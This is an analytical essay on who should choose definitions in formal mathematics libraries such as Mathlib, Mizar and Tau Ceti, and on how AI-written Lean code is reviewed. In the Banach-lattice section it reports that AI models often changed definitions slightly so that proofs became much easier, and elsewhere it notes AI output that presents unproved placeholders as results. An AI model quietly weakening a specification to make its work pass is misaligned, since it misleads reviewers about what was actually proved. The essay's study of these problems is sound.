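Rothgang explains in the Bonn slides that Mathlib is one integrated library because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other. Combining parts works only if they share definitions, so that nobody has to convert theorems from one version of a definition to another.

A contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request (PR), a set of edits that others can comment on line by line. Anyone may review it, and appointed reviewers can recommend it to the maintainers. Once a maintainer approves it, a bot adds it to the library. In the year before *Growing Mathlib* appeared, about one in three accepted PRs had a reviewer's recommendation first.

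This system dates from 2022. Until then, 25 maintainers handled everything from passwords to funding, much of it in a private chat channel. That July, the number of waiting pull requests rose so sharply that Commelin (2022), in *PSA*, called the situation a "minor crisis". Two months later, Commelin (2022), in *mathlib organization*, announced the reviewer group and compared maintainers to journal editors.

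Mathlib reviewers spend the most time on definitions. The Lean community's *Mathlib's values* explains that they check whether a definition captures the intended concept, is general enough, and has enough interface lemmas. A PR that adds or changes a definition generally doesn't qualify for the "easy" label, which marks changes that a maintainer can approve on sight.

Review often changes code that already compiles. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) reconstructed the history of thousands of pull requests and found 3,687 accepted ones whose first compiling version differed from the merged version. The count includes small corrections as well as redesigned definitions.

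Maintainers are supposed to discuss anything controversial with each other or the wider community. If they can't reach consensus, an admin team has to find a way to decide, such as a vote. According to the Lean community's *Admin team* page, the members of all the project's teams elect the admin team every year with equal votes, so contributors who belong to no team can't vote in the election.

A proposal can also fail without anyone rejecting it. Yin (2024), in *Rejected PRs*, asked for a label for pull requests that were well written but that reviewers would not accept, for example because they were not general enough or introduced definitions without good reason. These pull requests stayed in the queue, and their contributors got no clear answer.

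### Classical logic and generality

Mathlib's published values settle some disputes in advance, such as whether proofs may use the law of excluded middle, which states that every proposition is either true or false.

To prove that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational, let r be √2 raised to the power √2. If r is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If r is irrational, then a = r and b = √2 works, because r raised to the power √2 is (√2)² = 2. One of the two pairs works, but the proof doesn't show which. Constructive mathematicians do not accept this as a proof that such numbers exist. They want a proof of existence to supply the object, partly because you can then run the proof as a program.

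The Lean community gives three reasons for using classical logic. Most current research is not constructive, many standard results are not constructively true, and constructive proofs are often longer and harder. It says the choice was pragmatic and that it does not consider classical mathematics superior.

Reviewers also sometimes prefer a non-constructive definition because it avoids a technical problem in Lean. To remove repeated entries from a list, Lean needs a procedure that decides whether two entries are equal. If one theorem uses a procedure written for whole numbers and another uses the generic one that excluded middle provides, Lean may fail to recognise that the two resulting lists are the same.

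These are good reasons for a library whose users are mostly classical mathematicians, but they don't answer the constructivists' objection, because constructivists never claimed that their proofs were shorter. Anyone who wants constructive foundations has to build elsewhere, as the people who formalized constructive affine schemes did in Agda.

Generality is also one of Mathlib's stated values. Its calculus works over the p-adic numbers (which number theorists use as an alternative to the real numbers), and its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions. One broad definition serves more people than several narrow ones, and it is less likely to need changing once other projects depend on it. But a student who looks up the derivative finds a definition written for settings they have never heard of.

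The Lean community would like Mathlib to be accessible to people whose only experience of code is LaTeX, but "without compromising on the values above", which include generality. Generality therefore takes priority over readability when the two conflict, and readers have to rely on comments and tutorials. When Boldt and Hanson complained about Mathlib's definitions, they were objecting to priorities that the maintainers had chosen deliberately.

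### The review queue

Mathlib had 1,065 open PRs in September 2024, according to its triage dashboard, and 1,171 the following January (Buzzard 2025, *review/triage meetings*). The number reached about 1,500 in the summer of 2025 (*Growing Mathlib*) and just under 2,000 that September (Lean community, *How to contribute to mathlib*).

Most open PRs are waiting for something other than a reviewer, such as changes from their author or another PR they depend on. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for the year from October 2025 puts the review backlog at around 300 PRs and the median wait at about two weeks. The Initiative, a philanthropically funded organisation that employs several maintainers, calls this backlog the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

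Some PRs wait much longer. The dashboard reproduced in *Growing Mathlib* includes one that defined free monads, a construction from computer science. After 66 days in review, it had 146 comments and two approvals, but nobody was assigned to it.

Volunteers have tried several ways to keep the queue moving:

- Buzzard proposed weekly Zoom meetings, open to anyone, at which reviewers would go through PRs together.
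- Rothgang (2025), in *Starting a triage team*, recruited people to take turns spending about an hour a week on PRs that had stalled.
- Developers built the dashboard because GitHub, the site that hosts Mathlib, shows when a PR last changed but not how long it has waited in total.
- Software labels each PR by subject and, on an experimental basis, suggests a reviewer with suitable expertise and spare capacity.
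- Linters, which are programs that check code against a set of rules, catch many problems of style before a person looks.

The Initiative added a paid editorial team of research mathematicians. It aimed for contributors to get a response within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026.

Most of this helps a PR reach the right person sooner, but somebody still has to judge the definition. Xie and colleagues tested whether AI could do that by giving models versions of PRs that compiled and asking which were ready to merge. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly judged 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of those that reviewers had sent back or never accepted, so it approved nearly everything. Much stronger models have come out since, and the test counts every rejected version as a failure, even if the reviewer wanted only a small change.

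### Mathlib's rule on AI

In a September policy proposal, Rothgang (2025) suggested that contributors be required to disclose any use of AI in a pull request. AI and people make different mistakes, so Rothgang reviews their work differently. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, another maintainer, agreed and added that contributors who use AI would also need a different kind of feedback.

Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought disclosing AI use was irrelevant because everyone would soon be using AI. Moreira-Rosa argued that reviewers don't ask whether a friend helped, so they should judge the quality of the code and ban anyone who floods the queue with bad PRs. Niels Voss worried that if reviewers held AI use against a PR, contributors would have a reason to lie about it.

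Others tried to decide which uses of AI were worth disclosing. Yakov Pechersky used AI to autocomplete routine edits and saw no need to report that, but wanted contributors to say when AI had written a new definition or the statement of a lemma. Violeta Hernández pointed out that AI makes decisions its user may not be aware of. This seems the best argument for disclosing AI-written definitions, because a contributor who never noticed a choice between two definitions cannot explain it to a reviewer.

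Mathlib now allows AI-written code, but contributors must disclose which AI tools they used and how, understand everything the AI wrote, and be able to vouch for all the code. The contribution guide also warns that AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards. That warning dates from March 2026, before AI systems produced the formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Those proofs show how much AI provers have improved, but not that the definitions they write would pass Mathlib's review.

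According to Mathlib's values page, many reviewers are unwilling to review a PR unless its author is human, because their time is short and much of the value of a review lies in teaching newcomers. But disclosing AI use does not always prevent a PR from being recommended. The Lean community's *Maintainers page* lists a PR on piecewise linear functions that a reviewer had recommended to the maintainers. Its author credited the first proof to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, and later refinements to Claude Code. The PR added 151 lines and had 58 comments, some from bots.

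A larger offer went worse in February 2026, when Marcello Paris announced on the Lean chat server that a swarm of Claude agents had written about 28,800 lines of Lean, and listed results that might be useful to Mathlib (Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*). David Loeffler, a Mathlib reviewer, replied that many of them were already in the library and others had no proof. For example, `JacobiThetaTransformation` was a definition that stated the theorem of that name without proving it. `FejerKernelIdentity` stated only that `True` holds for every positive y and every x, which is not the identity it was named after.

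Paris answered that the repository had 981 proved theorems and that the unproved statements were deliberate placeholders for the agents to work on later. Paris wanted to know whether Mathlib's standards could be written down precisely enough for software to check some of them, and was not asking for anything to be merged.

Commelin personally thought that nobody was obliged to review AI-generated code, because it was so easy to produce. Such code also looks useful and polished, so Commelin wanted other projects to test it thoroughly before Mathlib considered it.

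Loeffler was right about the placeholders, and Commelin's reply is a reasonable way to protect reviewers' time. But Paris's question deserved a fuller answer than it got in the thread. Mathlib has guides to naming, style and review, yet *Growing Mathlib* lists "unwritten informal Mathlib policy" among the things that still need documenting. Outsiders and AI systems can't easily meet a standard that only reviewers know.

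### Mizar's committee

Mizar has had a library committee since November 1989. Grabowski and Schwarzweller describe its work in *Improving Representation of Knowledge within the Mizar Library* (2009). Three people headed the committee in its first twenty years, and Grabowski was the last of them, so this is an insider's account. For most of that time, the head accepted nearly every submission and personally improved it if necessary. In the early years, authors travelled to Białystok, Poland, to learn the system from its designers, and they all knew each other.

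Accepting nearly everything made more work for later authors. In 2003 Piotr Rudnicki needed some facts about polynomials that Robert Milewski had proved only for coefficients in a field, although a weaker assumption was enough. In *A revision*, Rudnicki asked the Mizar mailing list whether to accept the restriction, revise Milewski's articles, or "steal" the theorems and generalize them. He favoured revising the originals, and thought reviewing submissions before accepting them would have caught many such problems.

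Mizar introduced reviews in 2006. Referees grade each submission from A to E, and the lowest grade usually counts. A and B mean acceptance, C asks the author for substantial changes, and E means rejection. D means that the library needs to change before the committee can decide. One article got a D because it defined a new norm, or length, for points in Euclidean space. The library already had a norm for finite sequences of real numbers, but its definition was slightly too narrow to apply. The committee widened the old definition, which made the new one unnecessary.

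The share of submissions rated A or B rose from 10 out of 39 in 2006 to 34 out of 50 in 2007 and 45 out of 55 in 2008. Grabowski and Schwarzweller suggest that authors learned from the referees and that the library had become easier to build on. The totals include some resubmissions, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

They argue that review still could not keep the library in order because a referee looks at one article at a time. The committee therefore revises articles after accepting them, without requiring the original authors to redo their work. According to Mizar's page on revisions, people writing new articles can also prompt changes when they notice that an old definition could be more general. Between early 2006 and mid-2009, the committee released a revised library every two or three weeks.

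This solves the problem of authors who have moved on, but makes credit hard to assign. Grzegorz Bancerek originally formalized Zorn's lemma, a standard tool of set theory, but it appeared under Wojciech Trybulec's name after the committee moved the material to another part of the library. Other articles shrank to a small part of their original size as more general theorems made their contents trivial.

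The committee has also had to decide how much repetition to tolerate. In 2008 Josef Urban posted a list of more than 1,000 duplications. Andrzej Trybulec, who created Mizar, removed the repeated definitions and asked for Urban's program to be run after every revision. But Grabowski and Schwarzweller were wary of deleting duplicates automatically, because many were useful special cases. In 2010 they argued in *On Duplication in Mathematical Repositories* that repeating knowledge can be reasonable or even necessary.

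A library can keep a special-case definition and link it to the general one, as the Mizar committee did with absolute value. Mizar had one definition for real numbers (x if x is at least 0, and −x otherwise) and an unrelated one for complex numbers (the square root of the sum of the squares of the real and imaginary parts). The committee made the complex version official and kept the real formula as an alternative, with a proof that the two agree on real numbers. People who work with real numbers can still use the formula they know, and theorems about the complex version apply to real numbers too.

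### Letting definitions coexist, or fitting them together

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is organised like a journal. Authors submit entries and editors decide whether to publish them, but an entry doesn't have to use the same definitions as other entries.

For example, the analysis library that comes with Isabelle makes the dimensions of a matrix part of its type. This prevents anyone from adding matrices of different sizes by mistake, but makes it awkward to cut a matrix into blocks or use induction on its size. An Archive entry on Jordan normal forms, which are a standard way to simplify a matrix, stores the dimensions as ordinary numbers instead. Theorems about one kind of matrix did not apply to the other until a later entry, on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, provided a translation between them.

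Nobody had to win an argument before publishing either version, and each suited its authors' purposes. Later users had to choose one or translate between them. Lean users sometimes cite the Archive as a warning. In *sloplib*, a thread that Buzzard (2026) started about AI-written libraries, Shreyas Srinivas described the "AFP-problem" as "A jungle of poorly linked definitions and theorems." That is an outsider's impression, not a measurement. Even *Growing Mathlib*, a paper about a Lean library, credits the Archive with the strongest complex analysis library of any system, so tolerating rival definitions has not stopped people from building deep theories there.

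By contrast, a small team has to keep the whole design of Mathematical Components in view, because its algebraic structures form a single hierarchy and inserting a new one in the middle affects everything built on it. In this hierarchy, for example, a field is also a ring and a ring is also an additive group, so a theorem about additive groups applies automatically to every ring and field. Georges Gonthier's group developed much of the library while proving the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about finite groups, in Rocq.

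The hierarchy also requires each of its basic structures to come with a test for whether two elements are equal. That suits finite groups, where you can compare elements by computation. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary real numbers are equal, so the developers put analysis in a companion library that assumes classical axioms. The design worked very well for the theorem it was built for, but it made other mathematics harder to include.

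### What the maintainers' authority rests on

Mathlib's maintainers usually have research-level knowledge of some area of mathematics or computer science. Existing maintainers invite new ones for renewable two-year terms, and people become reviewers by submitting good pull requests and giving useful reviews. This process selects people who know the library well, but the current maintainers decide what counts as knowing it well.

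The maintainers' interests also limit what Mathlib covers. The contribution guide tells prospective authors to ask whether their topic falls within those interests, because otherwise nobody may be able to look after the code. It recommends a separate repository for other topics, such as combinatorial game theory. People in a field with no maintainer can still use Mathlib, but they have little say in its definitions.

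The best argument for the maintainers' authority is that by accepting code they agree to maintain it indefinitely, including when Lean changes or somebody reorganises another part of the library. A contributor can leave after a PR is merged, but the maintainers remain responsible for the definition. This responsibility seems a fairer basis for a veto than expertise alone, since many experts have never had to repair a library.

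Some Mathlib maintainers are paid for their time. Of the 28 people on the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page, five have posts at the Mathlib Initiative and three at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Two more work on formal mathematics at AI companies, one at Google DeepMind and one at Harmonic. Most of the others are academics. Whoever pays for maintainers' time affects which areas get attention, though none of this shows that an employer has influenced a definition.

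Maintainers also control the repository, since only they can give a pull request final approval. Mathlib is open source, so anyone who disagrees may legally copy it and develop the copy. Until recently this was not a credible threat, because a copy would have needed its own maintainers. In the *sloplib* thread, Buzzard asked what would go wrong if somebody made such a copy and paid for AI to extend and maintain it. Anne Baanen expected huge files and a large computing bill. Bryan Wang thought that if the library collapsed, it would be because AI companies would not cooperate as well as Mathlib's contributors do, and each would end up with its own private copy.

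## The view that human experts should choose

An AI-maintained copy of Mathlib would not depend on volunteers to repair it, so responsibility for repairs would no longer be a strong reason for the maintainers to choose its definitions. On October 16, 2026, seven prominent members of the Lean community gave a different reason in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), a reply to calls to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They argue that a formal library is worth little unless people use it to do more mathematics. They are optimistic about AI and want to use it extensively. They speak only for themselves, and mention that some colleagues whose opinions they respect strongly oppose large-scale formalization with AI.

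Their argument starts with theorems that nobody seriously doubts. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the Xena post *FLT* (2026), so a formal proof could add very little certainty. Any further value must come from how people use the formal version, such as generalizing it or connecting it to another field. The seven also say that part of the joy of formalizing by hand is discovering how to make a concept more elegant or better suited to your purposes, as Buzzard's group did with the localisation of a ring. On this view, choosing definitions is part of doing mathematics, and much of the benefit is lost if nobody thinks about a library in this way.

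They also make the stronger claim that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it could waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and disrupt the norms that research depends on. They fear that after one major failure it would be hard or even impossible to try again.

The argument is weaker when a theorem is new. OpenAI's written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was mostly incomprehensible, but its Lean version left little doubt that the result was correct. Avigad and colleagues accept this, though they call the formal proof a mixed blessing because of disputes over credit and the lack of attention to understanding.

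### Values and recommendations

The statement adapts Mathlib's published values to any formal library. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, summarises them as ten:

1. Rely on libraries that people manage, especially Mathlib.
2. Aim for thorough and broad coverage.
3. Generalize theorems and avoid duplicates.
4. Review additions in public.
5. Publish freely, as open-source code that works with other projects.
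6. Stay compatible with each version of Lean and Mathlib.
7. Be open to change.
8. Document and organize the material.
9. Link it to the existing literature.
10. Set standards and keep to them, because accepting bad code to fix later is counterproductive.

These values mainly concern how to run a library, and the first specifies who should run it. You could not use them to decide which definition of a graph to adopt. The tenth depends on a factual claim about how hard it is to repair a library later.

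The seven estimate that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. They ask people to contribute to Mathlib, write roadmaps, and give resources to Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier, a project whose AI agents have turned 41 texts into formal libraries. They also want a nonprofit platform on which mathematicians control the tools. So they would let AI write a lot, as long as people set the standards.

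### Sphere packing

Their main example of formalization done badly concerns sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 in 2016 and later won a Fields Medal. In March 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize the solution. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two wanted code that other people could read, maintain and reuse.

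The team chose the main definitions by hand. It defined a sphere packing as a set of centres and a distance r > 0 such that any two centres are at least r apart. A separate definition puts a ball of radius r/2 around each centre. The team also had to specify the paths for some integrals in the complex plane, because the Lean definition needed an exact path even though the choice doesn't matter on paper. It chose paths with horizontal and vertical sides because Mathlib already had a theorem for rectangular paths.

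The team also used Claude to refine code and explore ideas, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026). Cameron Freer, an MIT research scientist who builds Lean tools for Claude, submitted 36 pull requests in a few weeks, and the maintainers had merged 16 of them by the time they wrote up the project's history.

In that history, the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project write that Math, Inc., which has an AI formalizer called Gauss, contacted them in autumn 2025. Gauss had filled 30 gaps in their code, including an integral they had struggled with for months. The company submitted some of these results and then stopped writing to them. On January 29, 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, asked Hariharan to meet for coffee. Han wanted help with dimension 24, and when Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first,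 Han replied that Gauss had finished it.

The maintainers checked that Gauss had not modified any of their definitions, then agreed to a joint announcement. Gauss had completed the proof in five days, expanding the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. A further pass cut it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof had been easier than shortening it. Gauss had introduced many small definitions with few or no interface lemmas, where a person would usually have written the expression directly into the proof. It had also repeated itself, proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, and written some proofs hundreds of lines long.

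The team first planned to clean up this code, and it was still doing so in April. By October, according to Avigad and colleagues, it had decided it was better to throw the code away and do the job properly, still with ample help from AI. In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, a talk from that August, Hariharan (2026) treats "canonising" a proof as a separate job from verifying it.

In *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Math, Inc. calls organizing and maintaining formal knowledge the harder challenge and promises to help keep the code usable. The company never claimed that a proof that compiles is a finished product, and it had already used Gauss to reduce the code for both dimensions from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Auguste Poiroux, who helped start the company, said its team had been too small to improve Gauss and work on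 the project at the same time. Gauss's complete proof then surprised the team too. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," Poiroux said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*.

Avigad and colleagues write that Math, Inc. "tried to hijack" the project and contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of the technology. Avigad is connected to the project as Hariharan's PhD adviser. The maintainers' own account was friendlier. They had publicly invited AI companies to take part, and they called the announcement the start of a new phase of collaboration. The April paper, which Poiroux co-wrote, credits Gauss with a general theorem about modular forms that the team had wanted but did not strictly need. But the team did lose a part of the work, which it had set aside for a student's undergraduate thesis.

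The case supports human choice of the main definitions, because people had written them and Gauss built on them successfully. Most of the trouble came from proofs and auxiliary definitions that no person had designed. The case is weaker evidence that AI could not have designed these better. When Math, Inc. released an earlier Gauss project in September 2025, the Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio searched the code for Lean's keywords `structure` and `class`, which people use to organise new concepts, and found neither. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa replied in the same thread (Poiroux 2025, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*) that the AI would build abstractions if instructed to. Matthew Ballard expected experts to invent the structures, AI to fill in the proofs, and the experts to then revise the structures.

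### Fermat's Last Theorem

Jason Rute said in that thread that a project with many definitions, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, would be "a very different beast". Less than a year later, dozens of Claude agents formalized the theorem in 11 days. Their 13 million lines include 29,500 intermediate theorems, as well as definitions of many concepts that Mathlib lacked. According to Anthropic, the mathematical input from people consisted of occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The claim that AI cannot write definitions for advanced mathematics is therefore no longer plausible.

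It is less clear that anyone else can use those definitions. The code is unsuitable for Mathlib and, as Anthropic concedes, much longer than necessary. Asher, who is enthusiastic about the achievement, points out that the code proves background results only in the special cases that the main proof needs. Anyone who needs a more general version must therefore write a new proof. The code also takes nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib to compile.

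Buzzard's public comments seem to conflict. In Anthropic's announcement, he said that AI-written formalizations were now "robust enough to be built upon", but the October statement, which he co-wrote, says that this one probably has little ongoing value. Both could be right. The agents built one layer of theorems on another, so their definitions worked well enough for them to prove this theorem, but those definitions might not suit a number theorist who wants to prove a different one.

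Buzzard has continued a separate formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, with about £1 million of public money over five years. It follows a more modern proof. Buzzard had also promised the funder to add fundamental objects of number theory to Mathlib and to create a document that lets people explore the argument. Anthropic likewise does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand.

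These two cases are good evidence that a formalization aimed at one theorem can be nearly useless for the next. They are weaker evidence that such a formalization is worse than none, because neither original project stopped, though less determined teams might have given up, and a funder might not pay for a second proof of a theorem that a company has already checked. The cases also don't show what AI would choose if someone asked for a reusable library from the start, since both companies were trying to finish a proof.

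### Working at the pace of understanding

In 2026, a group of mathematicians who study Banach lattices tried a slower way of working with AI. A Banach lattice is an abstract version of a space of functions, in which one can ask whether f ≤ g and take the absolute value |f|. Banach lattices are useful for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements of its magnitude alone.

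At first the group used AI to formalize individual papers. De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval* that people closely reviewed only the main statement and the definitions it relied on. This review was necessary because the models often changed a definition slightly in a way that made the proof much easier. But it became impractical for more advanced theorems, because a reviewer has to check each definition, then the definitions it uses, and so on until they reach a library that people already trust.

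The group therefore started its own library in April 2026, on top of Mathlib. One member, David Muñoz-Lahoz, wrote it part-time with heavy use of AI and checked the definitions and organisation. Muñoz-Lahoz had previously spent about a month formalizing a single theorem without AI. After two months, the library was large enough to formalize three research-level results. The group admits the code falls short of Mathlib's quality, but says it deliberately chose a pace at which people could understand and trust the contents.

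Some of the benefits were mathematical. In one paper, only a Lean expert could have read the Lean version of the group's original theorem. While looking for a simpler statement, the mathematicians found new examples and equivalences that they believe they would otherwise have missed. After proving another result, they realised they should restate some of the library's concepts in terms of locally solid topologies, a more general setting. Many of the old proofs carried over unchanged, and the mathematicians learned why the more general setting was useful.

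This is the best evidence here for the October statement's claim that adjusting concepts is part of the purpose. But it comes from the group's own account of a few months in one field, when the library had a single contributor, and nobody built a faster version for comparison. The group also used AI to produce and revise much of the code, so its experience supports having people supervise definitions more than having them write each one.

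### Whether definitions have to suit human readers

The argument for human choice relies heavily on the idea that mathematics is for people to understand. William Thurston gave a well-known defence of this idea in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, where he argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics and that proving theorems is only part of that. *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes his appeal to communicate "ways of thinking" as well as definitions, theorems and proofs.

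Thurston also recalled proving theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the field. Many interesting questions remained, but people thought he was leaving little for others to prove. If one mathematician could have that effect, AI systems that produce millions of lines in days might too.

The Banach-lattice group had a similar experience on a smaller scale. GPT-5.4 quickly produced a technical construction relevant to phase retrieval, and within 48 hours the group had a Lean certificate that it was correct. The mathematicians, citing Thurston, wrote that they did not feel they had a proof. They went back to understand the argument, generalize it and find out where its ideas had come from.

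*Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), Nuccio's post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, argues that formalizing means reflecting on how to write the definitions, statements and proofs before writing them down. The formalizer produces a record of understanding. If so, people who hand the first step to AI give up much of what they wanted from formalizing. But this is mainly a reason for people to go on formalizing, as Buzzard is doing with Fermat's Last Theorem, and it doesn't follow that everyone else's library should contain only definitions that people chose.

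Asher argues that informal mathematics is an approximation that leaves out types and skips steps, and that people have put up with it because formal code was hard to write. As machines make this easier, Asher expects more mathematics to be written formally from the start, rather than informally and translated afterwards. Asher also expects machines to soon produce more formal mathematics than people can read, and argues that they can build only on what is already formal. If Asher is right, AI systems will be the main users of most definitions, and what suits them may matter more than what suits human readers.

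The likely size of such a library makes this hard to dismiss. Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. estimates that all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, some 4,000 times the length of Mathlib. Nobody could read more than a tiny part of that. But to know what an important theorem says, people only need to read the definitions its statement depends on. For the classification of finite simple groups, those definitions are a tiny fraction of the length of the proof. People could insist on understanding the definitions behind the statements they care about, and let AI choose those that appear only inside proofs. But a concept from inside one proof may later appear in the statement of another theorem, and by then a lot of code may depend on it.

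Libraries run by people already contain definitions that most readers find strange, such as Mathlib's very general derivative. Thurston's essay helps explain why this can be acceptable. It lists several ways to think about a derivative, such as a slope, a rate of change and the best linear approximation near a point, and distinguishes these from logical definitions. One formal definition cannot convey them all, but a library can supply theorems and explanations that do.

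Dong and colleagues have built a prototype along these lines for the Weil conjectures, which are results about counting the solutions of equations over finite number systems. Their website explains the proof in layers and connects the explanation to formal code. The top layer gives the strategy through analogies and slogans, such as the idea that it is enough to find a "Weil cohomology theory", a tool with certain properties. Lower layers explain how to construct one and deal with the technical obstacles, until the argument is detailed enough for a computer to check. Readers can follow the overall strategy and choose which parts to read in detail.

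They give a simpler example from probability. For independent random variables X and Y,

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y),

where Var measures how widely a variable is spread. The rigorous proof is short, but what guides mathematicians is the resemblance to Pythagoras's theorem. The formal definition of variance does not have to mention right-angled triangles for a reader to learn this, as long as someone has written the explanation and linked it to the theorem.

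This makes it less important for the definition itself to be easy to read, but somebody has to check that the explanation matches the code. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that slogans and analogies are very easy to get wrong. Avigad and colleagues report that in OpenAI's large release of mathematics, many of the informal write-ups differed from their formal counterparts in subtle or significant ways, so a mathematician who read only the informal version could be wrong about what the formal theorem states.

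The premise seems right in a limited form. For any theorem that people want to rely on, someone has to understand the definitions well enough to explain them and notice when they are wrong. The definitions don't have to be readable at first sight, and the person who understands them need not have chosen them. A mathematician can understand and approve a definition that an AI system proposed, as Muñoz-Lahoz presumably did many times.

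### Which people count as experts

Being a leading mathematician does not make someone good at writing definitions in Lean. In the sphere-packing project, Viazovska wrote the first version of the mathematical plan, but the maintainers give Gareth Ma, who was a third-year undergraduate when the work began, much of the credit for formalizing the fundamentals in a way that supported everything built on them.

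AI is also changing what people need to know to take part. Mitchell Taylor, a member of the Banach-lattice group, has published instructions for mathematicians who want to verify their own papers. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use them. Lukas Liehr, another member, verified a paper in Lean with almost no guidance, despite having no experience with Lean three months earlier. But more experienced colleagues then checked Liehr's work, and the group says it can reliably teach its standards to only a small number of people. Verifying your own theorem also requires less knowledge of the library than choosing a definition that other people will use for years.

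Avigad and colleagues favour libraries run by people, and Mathlib in particular, so their proposal would leave a lot of authority with their own community. Its members have the relevant experience, but they have also grown used to Mathlib's conventions, including those that puzzled Boldt and Hanson. Experts with equally good reasons can also want different things, as Nelson and Gouëzel did with graphs, and a rule that experts should choose would not have settled which of them Mathlib should follow.

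## The view that people should plan while AI writes and reviews

In Tau Ceti, one of the projects that Avigad and colleagues want people to support, AI both writes and reviews the library's code. According to Tau Ceti's README, people write and approve the roadmaps, which set out what the library should contain, and the rubrics for judging contributions. AI agents write all the mathematics in Lean, open the pull requests and review them. Anyone who spots a bad definition can file an issue, but an agent makes the repair.

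The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating the project, whose developers call it an experiment. The Lean FRO plans to keep investing in it until at least February 2027. Current roadmaps cover reductive algebraic groups, partial differential equations and several other areas.

Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, counted 6.5 million lines and 366,101 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in Tau Ceti, which is already nearly three times as long as Mathlib. How much other people use it is harder to measure. In August 2026, the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, listed only two packages that depended on the library, though Axiom has since proved the classification of finite simple groups as stated in Tau Ceti.

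### One definition, from roadmap to merge

If a matrix T has no inverse, the equation Tx = y may have many solutions or none. The Moore–Penrose inverse, written T†, gives the best available answer. It picks the x that brings Tx as close as possible to y, and if several do equally well, it picks the shortest. For example, let T double the first coordinate of a vector and replace the second with 0. Then T† halves the first coordinate and also replaces the second with 0. In finite dimensions, a linear map B is the Moore–Penrose inverse of T exactly when

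TBT = T, BTB = B, (TB)\* = TB and (BT)\* = BT,

where \* is the adjoint.

This definition entered Tau Ceti on October 9, 2026, according to *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026). It was part of a human-written roadmap on polar decomposition, a way of factoring linear maps. Much of the code came from an existing formalization by the company Kitware, so some of the choices in it may predate the project's own agents. The pull request that added the definition is number 13,805, counting both pull requests and issues, which gives an idea of how busy the project is.

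The table shows the route that a definition takes, as the README described it in early December.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | People plan an area, mostly in ordinary text with a little Lean | Propose or review changes, with AI help if they like |
| Claim | Contributors register what they intend to work on | Claim a topic, which agents then avoid by default |
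| Writing | A worker program picks a task and an agent writes the code | Choose the agent and the area, and pay for the computation |
| Automatic checks | Programs compile the code and check its style, documentation and size | Change the checks, if a human reviewer approves |
| Review | AI models apply the rubrics and return "approval", "changes requested" or "block" | Run a review, contest a verdict on their own pull request, or pause everything with a "hold" label |
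| Merging | A bot tests the change with the rest of the library and merges it | Add a "hold" label before the bot accepts the change for testing |
| Afterwards | Agents maintain the code | File an issue, or propose changes to the roadmap or rubrics |

People can intervene at every stage, and anyone who can comment on a pull request can put it on hold. But once they have approved the roadmap, nobody has to do anything more, so a definition can enter the library without anyone reading it.

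The rubrics therefore matter a great deal. Separate rubrics cover scope, correctness, reuse, attribution, interface design, generality, placement, naming, documentation, proof quality and deprecation (the retirement of old code). Under them, reviewers must be adversarial and look especially for formal statements that don't mean what they should, such as the definition of "even" that excluded 2; vacuous statements, such as a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other; and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", or moving a difficulty somewhere else without resolving it. The project archives the reviews, according to Tau Ceti's GitHub page.

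The Moore–Penrose definition that came through this process is correct but limited. It makes T† a linear map defined on the whole space, which always works for matrices but can fail in infinite dimensions. Suppose T acts on infinite sequences whose squared entries have a finite sum, and divides the nth entry by n. To undo this, T† has to multiply the nth entry by n. Applied to 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, that gives 1, 1, 1, …, whose squared entries have an infinite sum. So T† is undefined for that sequence, and no linear map on the whole space can be the Moore–Penrose inverse of T.

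Mathematicians who study inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one, mostly care about this case. Small errors in the data become large errors in the answer, because T† multiplies an error in the thousandth entry by 1,000. Clason and colleagues work in this field, and their own Lean library, AutoIP, defines T† as a linear map on only the part of the space where a best answer exists. They point out that the two definitions agree wherever both apply.

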